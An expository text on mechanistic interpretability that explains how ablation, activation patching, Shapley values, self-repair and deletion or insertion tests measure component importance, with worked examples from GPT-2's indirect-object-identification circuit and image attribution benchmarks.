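Published summaries can misstate the replacement value. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Neuron Shapley as a form of zero ablation, but Ghorbani and Zou replaced each removed filter's output with its mean.

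## What does deleting one part show when parts overlap or interact?

Even with a perfect replacement value, deleting one part of a network measures only what the output loses while every other part is still in place. This loss can differ greatly from what the part supplies, as in the earlier case of two heads that could each provide the right name.

### Two parts and three scores

Suppose a network has two parts with values $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. Removing a part sets its value to 0, which in this example means that nothing is there. If the output is $\max(a, b)$, either part alone is enough to keep it at 1. A photograph of two dogs is roughly like this, since either dog is enough for the answer "dog". If the output is $\min(a, b)$, the network needs both parts. The phrase "Nobel Peace" is more like this case, since a model needs both words to predict "Prize".

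With $u(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ remain, the two networks give these values:

| Parts kept | $\max(a, b)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When parts overlap or interact, a part's score depends on the summary rule. Occlusion scores a part by removing it from the full set, and the reverse rule scores it by adding it to the empty set. With only two parts, the Shapley value is the average of these two scores.

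| Score for $a$ (and for $b$) | $\max(a, b)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 0 | 1 |
| Add one part | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose two parts each have the value 1, and removing a part sets it to 0. If the output is their maximum, removing either part alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, although removing both reduces the output to 0. If the output is their minimum, removing either part reduces it from 1 to 0, so each part scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Adding each part alone, starting with both removed, reverses the scores, so each part gets 1 for the maximum and 0 for the minimum.

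Shapley values avoid both errors. As Covert and colleagues explain, they add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the difference between keeping everything and keeping nothing, and they give equal scores to parts that contribute equally to every subset. These two properties are enough to give each part a score of 1/2 in both networks. But because the scores are the same, someone who wants to disable one of the networks can't tell from them whether it takes one deletion or two.

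The number that distinguishes them is the *interaction*:

$$u(\{a,b\}) - u(\{a\}) - u(\{b\}) + u(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is −1 for the maximum and +1 for the minimum, and it equals the removal score minus the addition score. If the output were simply $a + b$, the interaction would be zero and all three rules would give each part a score of 1. The one-at-a-time rules are therefore safe when the parts' effects add up, but a researcher can't check this by removing parts one at a time. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and interactions can also involve three or more heads.

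### Corrupting a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Activation patching can also run in two directions. *Noising* runs the clean prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation, as the TransformerLens demo did for indirect object identification (IOI).

Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, and write $Y(p, q)$ for the logit difference when the network runs on prompt $p$ while the component keeps the value it has on prompt $q$. There are four possible runs:

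| | Component's value from $x$ | Component's value from $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network runs on $x$ | $Y(x, x)$ | $Y(x, x')$ |
| Network runs on $x'$ | $Y(x', x)$ | $Y(x', x')$ |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row. If we count "clean" as kept and "corrupted" as removed, noising is the removal rule and denoising is the addition rule for a network with two parts, the component and everything else.

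Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. Corrupting just one input of an OR gate doesn't change the output, and if both are corrupted, restoring either one repairs it. With an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks the output, and if both are corrupted, restoring just one doesn't repair it. They describe corrupting (noising) as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and restoring (denoising) as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, so neither result implies the other.

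Their imaginary circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize" shows another way to misread the results. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising detects only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A component that restores the answer may therefore just come after the components that computed it.

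### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the same four runs in the language of causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They call the result of noising the *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and the result of denoising the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

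$$\text{NIE} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x') \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$

(Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used the name for what they call the pure one.) Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(x, x) - Y(x', x) - Y(x, x') + Y(x', x')$$

So $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$. We can check this on the toy networks by treating $a$ as the component and $b$ as the rest of the network, with clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0.

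| | $\max(a, b)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(x, x)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Y(x, x')$ | 1 | 0 |
| $Y(x', x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $Y(x', x')$ | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | +1 |

The identity is pure algebra and holds for any four numbers. What matters in practice is how large INT is. Suppose that the output is the product of the component's value $m$ and the value $r$ of everything else. Then

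$$\text{INT} = \big(m - m'\big)\big(r - r'\big)$$

where the primes mark values from the corrupted prompt. The interaction is large when the change of prompt moves both factors a long way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. INT is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the greatest curvature of the function that turns the residual stream into the output. If that function is a flat plane over the relevant region, INT is zero.

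This problem is hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching a head leaves that information unchanged, and later layers combine it nonlinearly with the head's patched output.

The two directions agree much more closely for some prompts than for others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE, then correlated the two rankings.

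| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model must predict a year later than one in the prompt. In the subject–verb task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so neither the component nor the bypass changes much. The corrupted IOI prompt with three unrelated names no longer repeats a name. In GPT-2 medium, noising and denoising then give almost unrelated lists of important heads.

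Choosing very similar prompts reduces the disagreement, but it can also hide relevant components, so rankings that agree may still be incomplete. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly match, yet none of the IOI circuit's four *induction heads*, which help to detect the repeated name, is in the top 26 by NIE. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. The induction heads presumably rank low with swapped names because the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same on both prompts.

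Benchmarks can also hide the difficulty. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from written code, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such networks. A method may do well on those 99 without being tested on interactions.

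### What noising and denoising each miss in the IOI circuit

Head L9H9, the name mover from the first ablation example, behaves much like one part of the maximum. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, corrupting L9H9 in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, while restoring it in a corrupted run raises the difference by 2.575. The interaction is −2.281, and L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by PIE but twelfth by NIE.

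The heads that detect the repeated name behave more like parts of the minimum. The circuit has nine of them, counting the heads that supply them with information about the previous word. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 ranks that high by PIE. Restoring one of these heads in an otherwise corrupted run does little, because later heads lack the other information needed to turn its output into an answer.

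PIE is pure only in that it leaves out the interaction with a clean background. It still measures the component against the background of a network processing the wrong prompt, so neither score is the component's "real" importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend studying INT as a clue to a head's role instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems sensible, since computing it takes only the same four runs, though they concede that the sign of INT alone does not identify the role. For example, interactions are positive both for the heads that detect repetition and for the *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the right name.

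Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of deleting groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing those of the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the effect of replacing the circuit alone and far less than the sum of the two separate effects, 6.19. The same order held for 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so averaging alone does not explain the result.

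The heads outside the circuit help while it is intact but favour the wrong name once it is removed. Deleting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the intact network but raises it by 1.08 in the network without its circuit, so even the sign of their score depends on what else has been removed.

### Backup heads

Parts also overlap outside toy examples. Wang and colleagues found several copies of most types of head in their IOI circuit. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they deleted the three they had found all at once, expecting the model to fail at the task. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then traced which heads were writing the answer in the damaged network and called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers in the intact network.

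Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their runs, deleting the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Deleting the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The maximum follows the same pattern, since deleting its inputs separately has no effect but deleting them together removes the whole output.

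They also prove that no score based on looking at each component in the intact network can reliably find a backup. To see why, suppose the output is $\max(p, b)$ with $p = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the network also contains an unused component $n = 1$. In the intact network, $b$ and $n have the same activation, and slightly changing or deleting either one leaves the output at 2. They differ only after $p$ is deleted, when deleting $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0 and deleting $n$ leaves it at 1.

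Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice. If $E(h)$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions when they delete head $h$ from the intact network, and $E(h \mid P)$ is the size of the change when the heads in a chosen set $P$ are already missing, the score is

$$E(h \mid P) - E(h)$$

A high score means that the head matters more once $P$ is deleted. When $P$ was the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score computed from the intact network reached 66.5%. Measuring the heads only after the deletion, without subtracting their earlier effects, gave at most 76.7%.

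Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of this size would make the same heads matter more. They used as $P$ other sets of three heads whose deletion disturbed the output about as much. The figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disrupted. The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply $P$, so a researcher who has not yet found the name movers cannot use it to look for their backups.

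### How much of this is repair?

*The Hydra Effect* found the same pattern in a much larger model. McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all later layers held as they were. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later steps that rely on the layer.

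Some of the difference came from later attention layers, which added more to the answer after the ablation. In one example, an ablation at layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some also came from the late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer but lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it. By layer 23 of 32, this change in the MLP layers made up almost the whole response.

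When a component is deleted, weaker opposition from later components can look like repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component reads this and adds $-0.7x$, so together they contribute $0.3x$. Deleting the earlier component also removes the opposition it triggers, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Since the component's direct effect is $x$, the network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no backup has taken over. The deletion score correctly measures the component's net effect, while the direct effect leaves out the later component's response.

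Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair after ablating a head as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They tested heads across several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that for some tokens the logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

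One cause that they identified is almost an accident of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $\sigma$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $\sigma'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

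$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on that logit, and deleting the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5$, or −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

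Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Rescaling is therefore another way an ablation alters a network besides deleting information. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that many observed cases of self-repair result from putting a network in a state that did not occur in training, rather than from purposeful repair, as they had first assumed. They advise avoiding zeros or holding the scaling factor fixed during the ablation.

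### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component compares only its presence with its absence, so it can't distinguish a backup component that switches on when a signal disappears from an opposing component whose output rises and falls with the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

Their task was to judge a statement true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so one of the two was true and the other false. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict, which they call the *core*. If a core neuron has the value $A(x)$ on a statement and $A(x')$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

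$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{A(x) + A(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = A(x') - A(x)$$

The neuron's own value is a dose of +1, its partner's value is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, is 0.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, removes the signal for both statements (a dose of 0). Zero ablation instead reverses and doubles the signal for the true statement (a dose of −2) and doubles it for the false one (a dose of +2). The dose is more extreme when the two values are closer together. If they are 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation is a dose of −20 for the true statement.

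Every ablation that sets the core to some value therefore applies a dose, and the data determine its size. In a balanced dataset, the dose from mean ablation is close to 0 on average, though not for every pair. In resampling, the other input determines the dose.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units in the network contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced a unit's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the score for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict, and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution of unit $r$ was nearly a straight line:

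$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

In Gemma, one counterweight has a slope of −0.73 and an average constant of −0.22. The fitted line puts its contribution at −0.95 in the intact network, −0.22 when the core is neutral and +0.51 when the core's signal is fully reversed. The unit already opposes the core in the intact network, and neutralizing the core weakens that opposition, so the unit's contribution rises by 0.73. An experimenter may mistake this rise for a repair. Rushing and Nanda's example fits the same equation, with a constant of 0 and a slope of $-0.7x$.

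Of the 81 downstream units that Ahmad and colleagues tested in the four models, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The slopes also seem to reflect the networks' wiring. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, and this alignment can be computed without running the network. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it.

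They also tested the law on IOI, using the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Of ten later heads from the published circuit, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, a negative name mover, had the largest slope, at −0.89. The next largest was −0.13. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that L10H7 hurt performance by 1.25 in the intact network but helped by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit comes from a reduction in L10H7's negative effect.

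The result is strong evidence against the idea that self-repair always involves a dormant part switching on, but the law is less firmly established. In the four larger models, a unit counted as following the law if its slope was merely reliably different from zero, which tests whether the unit responds to the core but not whether the response is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted lines at three doses and used them to predict responses at two new doses, with a typical error of about 9% of each unit's range. A gentle curve through the same three points predicted those responses much better, with about one-sixth of the weighted squared error. They accept that the test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is straight. The law also fails beyond −1, where the response levels off. This is a serious restriction because many ordinary ablations fall outside that range,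 including mean ablation of L9H6 for 40% of prompt pairs.

The evidence on the four larger models also comes from one task, measured at a single word. The units tested were chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be more common among them than in the network as a whole.

The dose account and Gong's account of backups conflict less than they appear to. By the affine law, a unit contributes nothing in the intact network if $\text{own}_r = -\gamma_r$. A counterweight with these values would look dormant, then contribute $\text{own}_r$ once the core was neutral. Gong and colleagues found that deleting the name movers did far more damage when they held the recovered heads at their original outputs. This shows that changes in those heads sustain the task, but the result would be the same whether the heads had switched on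 or had stopped opposing the answer. Distinguishing the two requires testing intermediate doses.

### Which interactions single patches can miss

A circuit diagram usually combines measurements that researchers made one component at a time. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, the effect may be different after an earlier head is changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study what researchers can learn about such interactions from an experiment by looking at which internal states the network enters during it.

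Suppose that component $A$ feeds component $B$, and that $B$ normally computes $b = 2a$. On the clean prompt, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Patching $B$ alone changes $b$ while $a$ stays at 1. Patching $A$ alone changes $a$, and $b$ then follows it to $2a$. Now consider the term

$$g = (a - 1)(b - 2a)$$

The function $g$ is zero in every state that these two experiments can reach. If we patch $B$ to 5, then $a - 1 = 0$. If we patch $A$ to 3, then $b = 6$ and $b - 2a = 0$. Adding any multiple of $g$ to a theory of how the output depends on $a$ and $b$ therefore doesn't change how well it fits the single patches. But if we patch both components at once, with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, then $g = -2$, and the theories make different predictions.

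How complicated an interaction must be to go undetected depends on how the components are connected. When $B$ is a straight-line function of $A$, as here, even a product of two factors can go undetected. Kadu and colleagues prove that when the connection is a normalization step, only polynomials of degree 5 or more can go undetected, and that when it is a softmax or a gate (the nonlinear steps found in attention), no polynomial can. These results hold for idealized connections between two components, each summarized by a single number.

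For straight-line connections, patching one component at a time misses a share of the function that grows quickly with the number of components. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the values of $k$ components. This polynomial has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, and patching one component at a time can determine only $1 + 3k$ combinations of them. This leaves 3 of 10 undetermined (30%) with two components and 40 of 56 (71.4%) with five.

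In real networks, single patches can give some evidence of such an interaction, because activations scatter around any simple curve. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic theories, but the evidence was often weak. Kadu and colleagues estimated the counterpart of $g$ for each run and found that in 171 of the 185 its mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching. An interaction of this form could therefore be present but have little effect on the usual single-patch data.

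Whether such interactions actually occur is a separate question, which Kadu and colleagues tested on one connection in the IOI circuit. It runs from the *S-Inhibition heads*, which reduce attention to the repeated name, to the name movers. Write $L(s, t)$ for the logit difference when an S-Inhibition head has the replacement output $s$ and a name mover has the replacement output $t$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. Their test computes

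$$T(s, t) = L(s, t) - L(s, 0) - L(0, t) + L(0, 0)$$

This has the same form as INT, but for two particular heads instead of one head and the rest of the network. If $T$ is zero, the name mover's measured effect stays the same when the S-Inhibition head changes. Two of the four runs, $L(s, t)$ and $L(s, 0)$, hold the name mover at a chosen output while the earlier head changes, which single patching doesn't normally do.

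In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect across the tested states was only 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change for a single state within a run was typically 17.4%. Kadu and colleagues then preregistered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. The changes were small enough to meet both criteria in all eight templates. The researchers still describe the finding as exploratory because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit failed. Most of those heads' effects were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure.

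This is encouraging for combining single measurements, but it covers less than the 2.62% figure might suggest. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, which changes what the name movers output. The test blocked that route by fixing the name movers' output. It shows that the two heads' outputs add up almost independently once both are given, but not how much one output depends on the other. This is consistent with the large interaction for L9H9, which reflects everything that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts.

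Kadu and colleagues also could not have obtained the result by fitting a model to single patches. When they fitted a cubic polynomial to those data and used it to predict $T$, the typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

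## Can deletion tests tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Researchers use removal to evaluate explanations as well as to produce them. Suppose two methods rank the pixels of the same photograph differently. If one ranking better reflects what the network relies on, deleting its top pixels should damage the prediction more. This test doesn't require knowing the right explanation in advance, and its result doesn't depend on what people find sensible. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would score worse against a box that a person had drawn around the car.

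### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests. The *deletion* test starts with the whole photograph, removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The *insertion* test starts with an image in which every pixel has a replacement value, then restores the original pixels in the same order. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels out of $d$, and let $u(S)$ be the probability when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values. The scores are

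$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u(D \setminus T_k) \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u(T_k)$$

Each score is the area under a curve. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly in the deletion test, giving a low score, and rises quickly in the insertion test, giving a high score. Some studies stop before the last pixel. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the picture.

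Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value in the deletion test, but started the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They avoided a flat canvas for insertion because a network can classify an oval group of pixels restored to it as a balloon. They didn't blur in the deletion test because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but both rest on how networks respond to particular replacements, so the score depends on the replacement as well as the ranking.

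### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined similar tests for text. Their benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer. An explanation is a *rationale*, a set $r$ of words from the text $x$. If $m$ is the probability of the class that the model predicts from the full text, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

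A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's confidence drops a lot when those words are deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning its confidence drops little when only those words are kept. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient. In the review "dull plot, terrible acting", the word "terrible" alone may be enough for the model to answer "negative". But deleting it leaves "dull", so the model's confidence may stay high, and "terrible" would then score poorly on comprehensiveness as a rationale.

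Each of these measures amounts to a single point on the insertion or deletion curve, at one set size. DeYoung and colleagues use them to distinguish a *faithful* rationale, which the model relied on, from a *plausible* one, which merely agrees with human judgement. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best measures.

### The same tests for circuits

Researchers test circuits in the same two ways.

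| | Explaining a prediction | Explaining a network |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the chosen parts, $u(S)$ | Sufficiency, insertion | Ablate everything outside the circuit |
| Remove only the chosen parts, $u(D \setminus S)$ | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Ablate the circuit |

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by its *faithfulness*, *completeness* and *minimality*. Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $S$ keep their activations, and let $C$ be the circuit. The faithfulness test, which gave the figure of 87%, tests sufficiency by comparing $F(C)$ with $F(D)$.

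Completeness is more demanding. A researcher deletes the same heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full network, and the two should still perform alike:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(D \setminus K)\big| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness test again. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the network without its circuit to the network without any heads. That is a strict comprehensiveness test, because the heads outside the circuit should make no difference. The IOI circuit does not fully pass it, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the outside heads still affect the answer after the circuit is removed. Other choices of $K$ can expose missing backup heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all.

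Minimality requires each head in the circuit to make a clear difference for at least one choice of $K$. Without this criterion, the whole network would count as a perfect circuit. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported their circuit but also pointed to gaps in their understanding.

### A reversal without any strange inputs

The grade a deletion test gives an explanation can depend on the replacement value even when there is no off-distribution problem. For example, the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ outputs 5 at the input $(3, 1)$. Suppose the average input is $(2.5, 0)$.

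| Replacement | Drop for $x_1$ | Drop for $x_2$ | Deletion score, $x_1$ first | Deletion score, $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Means | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

With zeros, $x_1$ is the more important feature, and the ranking that puts it first gets the better (lower) deletion score. With means, both results reverse. We know exactly how this model behaves on every input, so neither result comes from putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

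The drop for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $r_i$ its replacement value. It measures how far the feature moves the output away from a reference point. The two rows of the table disagree because they use different reference points. Solving the off-distribution problem completely would not remove this disagreement, since someone would still have to decide whether to compare the input with zero, the average or something else.

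Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models of any size, when deleted features are replaced with zeros, ranking features by $w_i x_i$ gives the best (lowest) deletion score. Occlusion and RISE both produce this ranking on a linear model. The paper also considers adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. This changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best ranking then depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the largest weights should come first, which would favour methods that score a feature by how fast the output changes with it. This order appears to be wrong, because the noise is never negative and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Putting the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score. The main point still holds, because the two replacements favour different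 rankings.

### Which replacement, and which curve?

Real image networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues used the deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with 11 replacements, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The rankings changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a preferred method. Rankings for a vision transformer were similarly unstable.

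Insertion rankings depended less on the choice of replacement. Picard and colleagues measured how far off-distribution each partly replaced image was, using the distance between the network's internal representation of that image and the nearest one for a training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were off-distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images that were not. The insertion test starts from an image with no original pixels, so it gives better scores to pixel rankings that quickly bring the image back on-distribution. That could be why the choice of replacement matters less, and if so, the steadier rankings don't make insertion a better test of what the network does with ordinary photographs.

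Two earlier papers preferred deletion for a similar reason. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine both scores, and that the images at those steps are close to the original in deletion but close to the replacement in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharp, concentrated maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more of the secondary evidence. Preferring deletion favoured the papers' own methods, which both did less well than RISE on insertion, but the distances that Picard and colleagues measured support them.

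Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier work found that this combined score made rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of replacements and found that the score still depended on which one they used.

They trace the difficulty to a trade-off in which the existing replacements that removed the most information also produced the most unfamiliar images. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can add evidence as well as restore it. If a network identifies a husky by the snow around it, the generative model will replace the deleted dog with more snow.

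Their remedy is to construct a replacement image for each network by adjusting an image to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off than the other replacements, but partly by construction, because they measured lost information by the fall in the logits. When the activations in that layer are zero, the logits equal only the constants that the last layer adds.

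### Comparison with random deletions

A raw deletion score is hard to interpret because removing almost any large part of an input does some damage, so it is useful to compare it with the score for a random ranking. In *Look at the Variance!*, the insertion score on one network was 0.546 for RISE, 0.233 for a random ranking and only 0.154 for occlusion. Occlusion did worse than random on three of the four networks.

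Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built this comparison into a test for language models. They keep the words in a rationale $r$, remove the rest and compute

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original answer, $s(x^r)$ is the score when only the rationale remains, and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty text. They do the same for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the rationale beats, so an uninformative explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

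The comparison with random words partly controls for unfamiliar inputs, because a text reduced to random words is also unfamiliar to the model. The control would be exact only if keeping the chosen words and keeping random words produced equally unfamiliar texts.

Basu and Chakraborty removed words in two ways. *Deletion* takes them out of the text, and *retrieval infill* replaces them with words from other examples. Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. The full review scores 0.78 and an empty one scores 0.50. Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, with an NSR of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, with an NSR of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

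They then tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. The rationales were the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by the model's attention weights or by gradients. The largest gap between deletion and infill was for Llama 3.2's attention-based rationales on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their win rate was 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under infill. The gradient-based rationales had almost the same win rate under both, 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion but far lower under infill.

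Most gaps were much smaller. On short texts, the median difference between the two removal methods was 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty treat 55% as the minimum for positive evidence, and switching methods moved an attention-based explanation across that line in 5 of 28 cases. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, the two methods gave win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%. Agreement like this is better evidence than a high score under one method, and disagreement at least shows that the score is uncertain.

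Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method did worse than random words, with win rates below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient-based methods, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Most of the 18 were only slightly worse than random. Half were within five points of 50%, and only two were below 40%.

The direction of the gap also varied. On long film reviews, infill usually gave a higher win rate than deletion, for example 91.8% against 71.3% for Llama 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text. Replacing words with a padding marker was even worse. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the attention-based win rate was 59.8% under deletion but 13.4% with padding. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low figure to degenerate outputs, so it probably reflects the marker more than the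 explanation.

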